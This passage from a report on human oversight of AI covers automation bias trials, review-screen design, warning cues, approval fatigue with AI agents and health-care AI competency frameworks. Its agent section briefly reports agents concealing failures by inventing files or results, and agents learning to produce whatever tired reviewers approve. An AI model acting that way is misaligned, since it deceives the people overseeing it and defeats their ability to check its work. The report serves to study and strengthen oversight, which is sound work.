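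Reviewers can also lose accuracy by failing to use good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old and written cases differ from real patients, but the gap shows how much of an AI's accuracy can be lost when a person makes the final decision. Warning reviewers about automation bias would not narrow this gap and might widen it.

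The safest way for an organisation to find out whether its reviewers catch the software's errors is to have the software alone, staff alone and staff using the software decide the same past cases. If the software is rarely wrong, the test will need many cases. A system that is wrong 2% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If reviewers catch ten of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

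## Designing the review step

If such a test shows that reviewers miss too many errors, the organisation can change the review step before it changes the reviewers. It decides when reviewers see the AI's answer, what appears with it, how long they have and what they can do if they disagree.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A common remedy is to show reviewers the AI's answer only after they have judged the case themselves.

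*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in two experiments. Some participants judged each image first and then saw the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph. Each participant assessed 12 images with an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

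Seeing the AI's output first increased deference. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who also received an explanation written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first. Among the public, it was 8.4 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Final accuracy hardly differed between the two orders in either experiment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version published in August 2026, nevertheless concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

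That conclusion rests on few physicians. The 153 participants were spread over eight versions of the experiment, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is about four people. The "deferential" label is also rough, because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. Without AI, physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, someone who ignored the AI completely would still get two images with wrong suggestions wrong about 78% of the time and be counted as deferential.

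Other experiments give little support for having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Doing so did not help in the heart-sound study described earlier, where some participants gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

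Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can anchor on the physician's answer. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output then pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's suggestions included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. If a language model reads the reviewer's answer first, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. The system should therefore produce its output before the reviewer answers and keep it hidden until then.

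Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer form an independent opinion, but they can still abandon it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People who were least sure of their answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure. Only 27 people took part, but the result suggests asking reviewers to record their confidence along with their answer. If a reviewer then drops a confident answer, the review software can prompt them for a reason or send the case to a colleague.

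A record of reviewers' first answers also shows how accurate they are without the AI, which an organisation would otherwise have to test separately. This may justify the extra time even if judging first catches no more errors. Judging first makes less sense in emergencies, or where reviewers can't judge a case without the software. The EDPS suggests it only for tasks that are not time-sensitive.

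The same choice arises when a second person checks the first person's decision, known as the four-eyes principle. EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, in which the second person sees that decision, from a parallel version, in which each decides without knowing the other's answer. The parallel version avoids anchoring but requires two full reviews. An office could reserve it for decisions such as ending someone's housing support.

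### What to show with the answer

Most systems can give reasons for their output, but whether those reasons help a reviewer depends on their format and on whether the reviewer can check them.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that compared three formats for AI advice. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in their diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as an answer with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

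| Format of the advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's first answer | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that conclusion well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. They also followed correct diagnoses about equally often whether the reasoning behind them was right (90.8%) or wrong (94.0%), which would be surprising if they were checking the reasoning.

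Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. It kept its advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

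The list of five did worst at preventing errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. A benefits screen that listed the five usual grounds for refusal could have the same effect. A caseworker might choose the most plausible ground and never consider that the calculation was wrong.

An explanation is useful to a reviewer to the extent that it would look different if the answer were wrong. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so an explanation can persuade reviewers without helping them judge the answer. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and its explanations sound convincing in 95% of the right cases and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to only 90.5%. If the reviewer instead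 compares the figures with the file, and they match in 95% of the right cases but only 20% of the wrong ones, a match raises the chance to 97.7%.

In the Columbia study, members of the public could not tell whether the AI was right. When it was right, a language model's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 points for the prediction and a confidence score alone. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma. The explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, which was real but did not make the mole cancerous.

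If these effects stayed the same size, adding the explanation would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An organisation that only wants better results on average might therefore include it. If the reviewer's job is to catch errors, the larger loss of accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more.

Wrong suggestions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy in the same study, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. Medical students given the same task deferred more, which supports this. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and could not fall much, so the study can't show that experts in general resist a persuasive explanation. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation that left a lot out.

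A review screen that points to evidence may be safer than one that argues for a conclusion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions for decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. For a benefits claim, the screen could show which records the software used, how old they are, the calculation, and any facts that count against the recommendation. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping explanations short in routine cases and showing more, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's.

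### Warning cues and what happens when they are wrong

Reviewers can't examine every output equally closely, so a designer may add a cue that shows which ones deserve suspicion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a planned randomised test of such a cue. The trial will enrol about 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training in using language models. They will assess six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. The researchers will insert serious errors into three of the recommendations.

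Half of the physicians will see only the recommendation. The others will also see ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case. To choose the colour, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate how confident they are in the recommendation:

- **Red:** their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
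- **Green:** all three are 100% confident.

The registration lists the trial as not yet enrolling and gives no results. The main measure will be a score for a physician's overall reasoning on both correct and flawed recommendations. A higher score with the cues would therefore not show how many more of the planted errors physicians caught. Like the experiments described earlier, the trial includes far more errors than a reviewer would normally see.

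Planted errors may also make the cue look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the models that rate a recommendation did not make the planted mistake. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one, and one of them, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as ChatGPT.

Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families did little or no better than its best member at judging how sentences relate to each other.

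Better models do not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among the leading models they tested as judges. Approval from AI judges is therefore least reliable for mistakes that many models make, which are the ones an organisation most needs a person to catch.

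A cue that misses too many errors can leave reviewers catching fewer than they would without it. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without a cue. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green, because they relax when they see green. If the cue marks 70 of 100 errors red, reviewers catch 56 of those and three of the other 30, or 59 in all. If it marks only 40 red, they catch 32 of those and six of the other 60, or 38 in all. With these numbers, the cue helps only if it marks more than about 57% of errors red.

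Before using warnings, an organisation should measure how many real errors they miss and how reviewers behave when no warning appears. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. Showing warnings without a green signal is also safer, because the absence of a warning seems less like approval than a green signal does. A warning should give a reason that the reviewer can check, such as "the two income records differ by €400". Checks that don't rely on a language model, such as comparing a total with the sum of its parts, are less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes.

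### Time, authority and somewhere to send a case

A well-designed interface is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it or is afraid to disagree with the AI. In its 2025 report, EDPS sets out measures for the organisation as well as the software, starting with decent working conditions, including stable contracts and healthy hours. It gives the example of subcontracted content moderators, who may have only seconds to judge whether flagged material, which includes violence and child abuse, is harmful. Many of them have no mental health support.

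EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time for the kind of judgement involved. Suppose 80% of benefit files take two minutes and 20% take 12 minutes because the caseworker has to telephone someone, so the average is four minutes. A limit of two minutes per file would suit most files but fail the claimants whose cases most need a person, and a limit of four minutes would still be too short for the calls. The office should instead set a daily workload based on the average and let caseworkers divide the time between files. If the total is more than the staff can do, the office has to select fewer files for review.

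Reviewers also need to be free to override the system. According to EDPS, operators have real control only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for doing so. A rule against punishing overrides helps, but caseworkers will also notice if their manager asks about overrides and never about approvals. When an error gets through, EDPS advises organisations to examine the number of alerts, the procedures and the design of the tools before blaming the operator.

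Small interface details can also discourage operators from rejecting a decision. The EDPS warns that even the colours used to display a decision can lead an operator to accept it too quickly. A large green "Confirm" button beside a small grey "Override" link makes acceptance look like the expected choice.

Many systems have reviewers give reasons only when they disagree. EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain a rejection. If an approval takes five seconds and an override requires a four-minute form, ten overrides take a caseworker 40 minutes. Requiring a short reason for both removes most of this difference in time. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 60 decisions would take 20 minutes.

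Reviewers soon start filling a box marked "Reason" with "checked, agree". It is better to ask them for a fact that the decision depends on. For the seasonal worker whose housing claim the software recommends refusing, the question could be "In which recent month was the claimant's income above €800?" A caseworker who tries to answer will find no such month since the job ended, and so discover the mistake.

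Some cases will be beyond the reviewer's knowledge or authority. Reviewers who have nowhere to send these cases have to guess, and accepting the output is usually the easiest guess. An escalation route needs a named person or team, a deadline for their answer and a rule for what happens in the meantime. The benefits office, for example, should hold the refusal letter and continue any existing payment. Escalated files should count as completed work, or caseworkers with a daily target will avoid escalating them. Reviewers also need a way to report suspected faults in the software.

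### Approval requests from AI agents

Reviewing an agent is harder than reviewing a single output because the reviewer has to follow a series of actions, often while trying to get their own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes people less able to oversee them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stops to ask for permission. After many harmless requests, people approve without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose track of what the agent has done, which makes it harder to judge a request that matters. With long use, they may also lose some of the skill they need to judge such requests.

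Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can distort the agent's training. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, without its actions getting any better.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from early studies and developers' accounts of their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the shortcuts that developers use when overseeing software agents. Mitchell and colleagues mention two that experienced developers take: assuming that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Both save time, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when the tests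 miss a fault.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that no interface can make up for an exhausted reviewer. The second reply is convincing. The first does not settle how well people can learn to supervise agents, which would take studies lasting months or years to establish.

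Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, though they did not test them. Some reduce the number of approval requests. The organisation can set limits within which the agent needs no approval, and let software check anything that requires no judgement. The agent can also finish a task and then present all the changes together, with the old and new versions side by side. Grouping works well for 30 related edits to a document, which someone can undo. It would be dangerous for 30 payments to different suppliers, because the reviewer could miss one fraudulent payment among 29 ordinary ones.

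Other remedies improve the requests that remain. Suppose a purchasing agent asks, "Supplier details updated. Continue with payment?" The person has almost nothing to judge. A useful request would show:

- **The exact action:** pay €18,400 to a supplier, using a bank account that the agent changed today.
- **What is different:** the old and new account numbers, side by side.
- **The source:** an email that arrived this morning, with a link to it.
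- **What nobody has checked:** whether the supplier really sent the email.
- **The consequences:** the bank will send the money at 4 p.m., and the company may be unable to recover it.
- **The choices:** pay the new account, pay the old one, hold the payment or ask a colleague. If nobody answers, the payment waits.

The action and amounts should come from the command the agent is about to carry out, because the agent's own summary can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files or results. They also suggest asking a short question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption the approval rests on. Here the assumption is that the email is genuine, which the reviewer could check by calling the supplier's usual number. If the same question appeared on every request, people would soon learn to click past it.

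### One review screen, before and after

In the housing claim, the software averages the seasonal worker's €12,000 over a full year and recommends refusal, even though the income stopped eight months ago.

| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opening view | "REFUSE" in red above the file | The claim, the €800 monthly limit and the claimant's income for each month, with no recommendation yet |
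| Caseworker's own view | Not requested | Eligible, ineligible or can't tell, and how sure |
| Basis of the recommendation | "Ineligible: income. Confidence 97%" | €12,000 ÷ 12 = €1,000, with a link to the tax record |
| Warning | None | "No income recorded for the last eight months. The calculation uses a yearly average." |
| Choices | Large "Confirm" button, small "Override" link | Approve, refuse, ask the claimant or escalate, in buttons of the same size and colour |
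| Reasons | A long form for overrides only | One fact that supports the decision, whatever it is |
| Time | Two minutes for every file | A daily workload that allows for telephone calls |
| If the caseworker is unsure | No option | A named specialist answers within two days, and no letter goes out before then |
| Faults in the software | No way to report them | A box marked "This may affect other claims" |

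The new screen takes longer to use, so the office might keep it for recommended refusals, where a mistake could leave someone without a home. It should also try both versions on old files with known answers, including many that the software got right. If the new screen raises the catch rate only by making caseworkers suspicious of everything, the false override rate will rise too. The office can then remove parts one at a time to see which are worth the extra minutes.

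A caseworker with two minutes sees a firm recommendation to refuse on the old screen and has no obvious reason to doubt it. With the new screen, the caseworker first sees eight months without income, marks the claimant as eligible and is fairly sure. The recommendation to refuse then appears with its calculation, which makes it easy to see the conflict between a yearly average and a monthly limit. The caseworker calls the claimant to confirm that the job has ended, approves the claim and ticks the box about other claims. The report goes to the person responsible for the averaging rule, with a list of other recent refusals in which the claimant's income had stopped before the decision.

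## What health-care frameworks expect of each role

The redesigned review screen relies on people besides the caseworker to correct the averaging rule, train the staff and answer escalated cases. Health care has several competency frameworks, which list what people in given roles should know and be able to do. These frameworks differ on which skills the person reviewing AI outputs needs.

### How the NHS framework works

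Davies, Abdulhussein and colleagues (2023) list 195 capabilities for staff of England's National Health Service (NHS) in *AI and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability framework*, which they wrote for Health Education England, the body then responsible for training NHS staff. They reviewed the literature, held three workshops with early-career digital leaders, companies and educators, and revised their draft after a survey with 49 responses. The framework therefore records what these people thought staff should know, and doesn't show that staff with these capabilities catch more errors.

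Each entry has four parts, as in this example:

- **Domain:** the subject area. There are six, and this entry comes from section 6.2 of the AI domain, on using and implementing AI systems.
- **Capability statement:** a sentence in the first person. Here the person knows how to respond if an AI system fails, and can start an alternative process.
- **Role:** the groups that need the capability, here "Embedders" and "Users".
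- **Level:** a number from 1 to 4 that rises with complexity and depth. This entry is at level 1.

Staff can use the entries to find gaps in their knowledge, educators can compare their courses with them, and managers can plan training. Davies and colleagues chose the word "capability" deliberately. They leave core competencies to more specialised frameworks and assume that readers can already do their own jobs. They compare AI to an MRI scanner. A clinician can use one without being an expert in physics, but needs to know when to use it, how to interpret the results and how to explain them to patients.

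### Five archetypes

The roles, called archetypes, come from NHS AI Lab and Health Education England's *Developing Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI* (2022). Health Education England illustrates them with tri-X, an invented tool that selects which chest X-rays radiologists should look at first. The table's last column applies the archetypes to the invented benefits office.

| Archetype | Main work | With tri-X | In the benefits office |
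|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | Sets national policy and rules | Writes the standards of evidence the tool must meet | The ministry that regulates automated decisions |
| Driver | Leads local strategy and buying | Compares the tool with other solutions and funds its monitoring | The director who buys the software |
| Creator | Builds and tests the tool | Checks the data for bias and validates the model | The supplier's developers |
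| Embedder | Installs, evaluates and supports it | Reviews the test results, trains users and plans for failures | The team that connects the software to tax records and trains caseworkers |
| User | Works with it | Overrides it where appropriate and reports suspected errors | The caseworker |

An archetype describes what someone does with AI, whatever their profession or seniority. Most people have one, but a radiologist could help design tri-X as a Creator, test it for a hospital as an Embedder and read X-rays with it as a User. This radiologist would know the tool's weaknesses well but might be slow to find fault with something they had helped build.

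Health Education England notes that some Creator and Embedder jobs are still uncommon in health care and that the NHS will have to create them. Until a hospital has Embedders, either busy Users do that work or nobody does.

### Who does what when a person is in the loop

Section 6.2 explicitly describes people working with AI as humans in the loop. The table summarises the section's 11 statements, using the roles from Health Education England's *Artificial Intelligence*, the online version of the AI domain. None of the statements applies to Shapers.

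| Level | What the person should know or do | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI confidently to work more efficiently while keeping quality and safety | User |
| 1 | Respond when an AI system fails or is unavailable, and start an alternative process | Embedder, User |
| 1 | Understand why staff should share lessons from failures | Creator, Embedder, User |
| 2 | Know AI's limitations and how to respond when it contradicts clinical intuition, and keep a "critical eye" | User |
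| 2 | Justify when AI is and isn't appropriate | Driver, Embedder |
| 2 | Maintain clinical skills to prevent deskilling | User |
| 3 | Know the stages of introducing an AI system, from risk assessment to monitoring | Driver, Creator, Embedder |
| 3 | Set the thresholds at which AI that monitors chronic conditions raises an alert | Driver, Creator, Embedder, User |
| 4 | Select suitable AI methods | Creator, Embedder |
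| 4 | Understand artificial or simulated training data, and design tests with real data | Creator, Embedder |
| 4 | Work out the full cost of an AI system | Driver, Creator, Embedder |

One statement says Users must deal with cases where AI contradicts clinical judgement, but it doesn't say what a good response would be, such as repeating a measurement, asking a colleague or checking what data the system used. Another says they should know the legal and ethical implications of following or overruling a recommendation.

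Users and Embedders share responsibility for responding to failures. This works when a system crashes, because everyone can see that it has stopped. When a system keeps running but its answers get worse, the decline is harder to notice, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Health Education England makes Drivers and Embedders responsible for detecting such declines, so Users depend on them for warnings.

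Four archetypes are expected to be able to set alert thresholds, which makes sense because each has part of the necessary information. For example, Users know how many alerts they can handle, Creators know how the model behaves, and Drivers know how many staff the hospital can pay for. But the statement doesn't specify who decides when they disagree. A hospital should name one person to decide, or the threshold may stay where the supplier set it.

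Section 6.2 presents deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through regular use of automation, as a problem for Users to prevent in themselves. In another domain, Davies and colleagues ask Drivers and Embedders to ensure that staff keep their core skills when digital technology is introduced. Users need that support because a radiologist can't practise reading scans without AI if the hospital's software always shows the AI's answer first.

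The levels are less convincing. Using AI confidently is at level 1 and keeping a critical eye is at level 2, but second-checking automated decisions in patient care, which is in a different domain, is at level 4. The levels measure complexity and don't determine when someone may start using a tool. Still, if a manager trained staff one level at a time, they would use AI confidently long before they could check its decisions competently, which reviewers need to be able to do from the start.

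### Should users learn about automation bias?

Section 6.3, on evaluating AI systems, contains the statement that names automation, anchoring and confirmation biases. (Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.) Health Education England assigns this statement only to Drivers and Embedders. Users have to know the main types of bias in AI systems, but they don't have to learn the names of their own biases.

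One argument for this division is that Drivers and Embedders control much of what causes automation bias, including the choice of tool, the workload and when the AI's answer appears. The earlier trial with physicians trained in AI literacy also suggests that knowing about the bias gives Users limited protection. Under the "critical eye" statement, Users should still be aware of how AI may influence their decisions, which a nurse can do without knowing the term "anchoring".

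The case against is stronger, because the statement for Users mainly covers what to do when AI contradicts their intuition, and a doctor who has seen the AI's answer first may never notice a contradiction. Users need to know that agreeing with the AI can also be a warning sign, and the phrase "critical eye" doesn't convey this. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, aims to make the overseers themselves aware of automation bias.

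Health Education England's own tri-X example also contradicts the division, because Users are expected to prioritise X-rays "with awareness of the potential for bias in the human-AI interaction". The simplest solution is to give the statement to all three groups, with a different task for each. Users would learn to recognise the bias through examples from their own tool, Embedders would measure how often it occurs, and Drivers would change the working conditions that make it worse.

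### What the NHS text leaves out about language models

The NHS framework appeared in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and its AI domain describes an earlier generation of software. Its examples of virtual assistants are Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. One statement, which applies to all five archetypes, describes all health-care AI as "narrow", meaning that developers train it for one specific task. This description fits a tool that looks for fractures but not a general-purpose language model, which can summarise a patient's file, suggest a diagnosis and write to the patient.

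The framework makes Drivers and Embedders responsible for deciding when AI is appropriate. This assumes that a hospital chooses a tool, tests it for one purpose and then hands it to Users. A doctor who pastes a difficult case into a chatbot makes that decision alone, without an Embedder's training and often without any local test of how well the chatbot handles such cases.

The AI domain also has no statement about comparing a generated summary with its source or supervising an agent that takes actions. Its statements on fallback procedures, conflicting judgements and deskilling still apply. Davies and colleagues meant the framework to be updated over time, and the online AI domain lists its next review date as February 2024. A hospital that uses the framework today should add its own statements on language models.

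Newer frameworks will face the same problem. Tsuei's *AI Competency* (2026) asks whether educators should update AI competencies at fixed intervals or when certain changes occur. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the arrival of agents that can change patient records should prompt an immediate review. In the United States, the Association of American Medical Colleges is preparing national competencies for medical students and practising doctors, and its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* gives fall 2026 as the target for the final report.

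### One list for every clinician

Some frameworks describe only clinicians. Russell, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*, interviewed 15 US experts in early 2021. They included nine from medicine, two from nursing and one from pharmacy, and three scholars who were not clinicians. From the interviews, the team developed six domains:

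1. Basic knowledge of AI.
2. Its social and ethical implications.
3. Consultations with patients that involve AI.
4. Evaluation of AI tools using evidence.
5. Changes to teams and workflows.
6. Continuing learning and improvement.

The first five domains contain 25 subcompetencies. The sixth has none, although it is meant to keep clinicians' knowledge up to date.

Russell and colleagues expect every clinician to be able to describe a tool's statistical properties and explain how to use them when interpreting outputs. The NHS statement on measures such as sensitivity and calibration applies only to Creators and Embedders. The American list is better on this point because, as the earlier prevalence example showed, a tool's flags can be far more reliable in one population than in another. A doctor doesn't need to calculate the figures, since an Embedder can supply them, but has to understand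 what they mean for the patient.

The list covers the reviewer's own mistakes less well. It requires clinicians to exercise judgement when they apply AI recommendations, but no subcompetency names automation bias or deskilling. The list also holds clinicians responsible for every decision about a patient's care, including those that AI supports. If they lack the time or information to question the output, that responsibility makes them the "moral crumple zone" described earlier.

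Russell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their experts said that competent clinicians need to work in "AI-capable organizations" that can evaluate and monitor tools. Bonnie Miller, a co-author, told a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Professions Education* (2023) that an organisation's capability depends on its resources and routines as well as its staff. However, the list contains no competencies for the managers who control those resources, perhaps partly because the team didn't interview any hospital administrators.

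### Three tiers for language models

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, propose a framework for clinicians who use language models and agents. They divide the skills into three tiers:

- **Tier 1, for all clinical staff:** writing clear instructions for the model, supervising agents, checking outputs, protecting privacy, and telling patients when AI is involved.
- **Tier 2, for "superusers":** interpreting accuracy figures for different groups of patients, finding out how a system fails, deciding where its outputs enter the workflow, and watching for deskilling.
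- **Tier 3, for leaders:** setting policy, approving changes to models and monitoring them until the hospital retires them.

A tier 1 clinician might notice that an agent handling a repeat prescription has asked for the patient's social history, which it doesn't need, and refuse the request. In Cao and colleagues' example of tier 3, a director oversees an agent that writes discharge summaries. Its accuracy falls below the required 95% after the hospital changes its note template. The director restores the previous version while technicians fix the new one. If the hospital can't restore it, staff turn the agent off and write the summaries themselves.

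The tiers don't require every nurse to learn to audit a model, which would be unrealistic, and Cao and colleagues say that hospitals should give superusers and leaders protected time. But tier 1 is demanding for a foundation, because it requires ordinary clinicians to monitor an agent's planning and actions, check its sources and step in when its confidence is too low. A nurse with a full ward is likely to develop the approval fatigue described in the previous section. The hospital would first have to limit what the agent can do and how often it asks for permission.

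Cao and colleagues' framework is a viewpoint that draws on earlier research, and they say it still needs testing at several centres. They also doubt that smaller community hospitals could run the committees that tier 3 requires.

The three frameworks place the same skills with different people:

| Skill | NHS framework | Russell and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an individual output | Users | Every clinician | Tier 1 |
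| Knowing about automation bias by name | Drivers and Embedders | Not listed | Not listed |
| Interpreting accuracy figures | Creators and Embedders | Every clinician | Tier 2 |
| Preventing deskilling | Users for themselves, Drivers and Embedders for staff | Not listed | Tier 2 |
| Supervising agents | Not listed | Not listed | Tier 1 |

None of these lists requires front-line staff to know about automation bias by name. Although this is the most studied weakness of human reviewers, a hospital that adopts one of the lists unchanged could therefore train its reviewers without explaining it.

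### What patients are expected to do

These frameworks treat patients mainly as people whom clinicians should inform. Cao and colleagues want clinicians who use AI to tell their patients so, and Russell and colleagues want clinicians to explain the risk and uncertainty in its outputs. *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology* (2025), a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, gives patients a more active role.

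The commentary defines critical AI health literacy as the ability to use AI to examine what affects one's health, judge whether its outputs are biased or serve an institution's interests, and act on the result. Patients should compare several sources and use AI as a "thought partner" instead of an "oracle". Knowing how to write a good prompt is only the minimum. The goal, which the commentary calls "algorithmic resistance", is to use AI to challenge institutional priorities that conflict with the patient's values.

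Two examples come from the authors' own care. One author took ropinirole for restless legs syndrome, and by 2024 the drug was making the symptoms worse. Through an online patient community, she learned of 2021 guidelines that no longer recommended this type of drug as the first treatment. She downloaded the guidelines and used GPT-4o to write a one-page summary for her doctor. The doctor read it, reviewed the guidelines and agreed to change the treatment, and two months later the patient was sleeping better.

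The other author needed a new implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. His health system's contracts excluded the brand he had used safely for 18 years. He used several AI models to compare the devices and write an appeal, and the commentary reports that this changed the decision about his care.

The first example shows good checking. The patient knew her own symptoms, which she couldn't have learned from a guideline, and both she and the doctor went back to the original document instead of relying on the summary. But two successes chosen by the people involved can't show how often patients using AI reach the right conclusion. The commentary cites evidence that people often can't distinguish AI advice from a doctor's and may trust wrong AI advice. It also warns that commercial chatbots lack the protections of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that many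 patients lack the internet access or skills to use them.

A hospital shouldn't count patients as a safeguard against its own AI's errors, because they usually can't see how the AI works and the sickest may be unable to check anything. The hospital can still use what patients know, for example by showing them an AI-drafted list of their medicines and giving them an easy way to correct it.

### Which expectations can be tested

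A framework is most useful for choosing reviewers if an assessor can observe whether a person meets it. Of the 11 NHS statements on using and implementing AI, seven describe something an assessor could check, such as starting a fallback process or setting a threshold. The other four describe awareness, understanding or confidence, including the "critical eye" statement, which matters most for catching errors. This is a serious problem if a hospital treats a completed checklist as proof that its reviewers are competent, but less of a problem if staff use the framework to find gaps in their own knowledge, as Davies and colleagues intended.

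Of the 25 subcompetencies in Russell and colleagues' list, 11 begin with "describe", "explain", "identify" or "summarize". A written exam can test these, but someone could explain false alarms correctly and still fail to recognise one. Others, such as demonstrating "comfort and humility" with patients who bring their own data, would be hard to score consistently.

The National Academy of Medicine commentary offers no test for patients. An educator could check whether someone can find a false claim in a chatbot's answer by comparing it with a guideline, but there is no agreed answer to whether a patient was right to resist a hospital's priorities, because that depends on values.

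Cao and colleagues' framework is the easiest to test because it gives an observable action for each skill. In tier 1, for example, the clinician finds and corrects an invented reference or dose in a draft by checking it against the patient's laboratory data and trusted guidelines. An assessor should also measure the false override rate, because otherwise a clinician who rejects every dose would pass. The framework sets no pass mark, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that good exam results don't guarantee better patient outcomes.

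Tsuei warns that assessors may measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters. A trainee might find every invented dose in an exam but not understand that a model's performance can change, and so keep trusting the model as it gets worse. An assessor could test for this by making the AI less accurate partway through a series of cases.

The NHS's "critical eye" could become testable in a similar way. A hospital might give a radiologist 40 past scans with AI outputs, ten of them wrong. To pass, the radiologist would have to correct at least eight of the ten wrong outputs and change no more than two of the 30 correct ones. The right pass marks would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

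## What workplace, school and public frameworks expect of each role

Frameworks outside health care have to cover a wider range of situations, from a pupil asking a chatbot for homework help to an official who can refuse someone housing support. They include less about particular tools than the health-care lists do, and more about what everyone should know. In the EU, the AI Act gives employers a legal reason to use them.

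### The duty to support AI literacy

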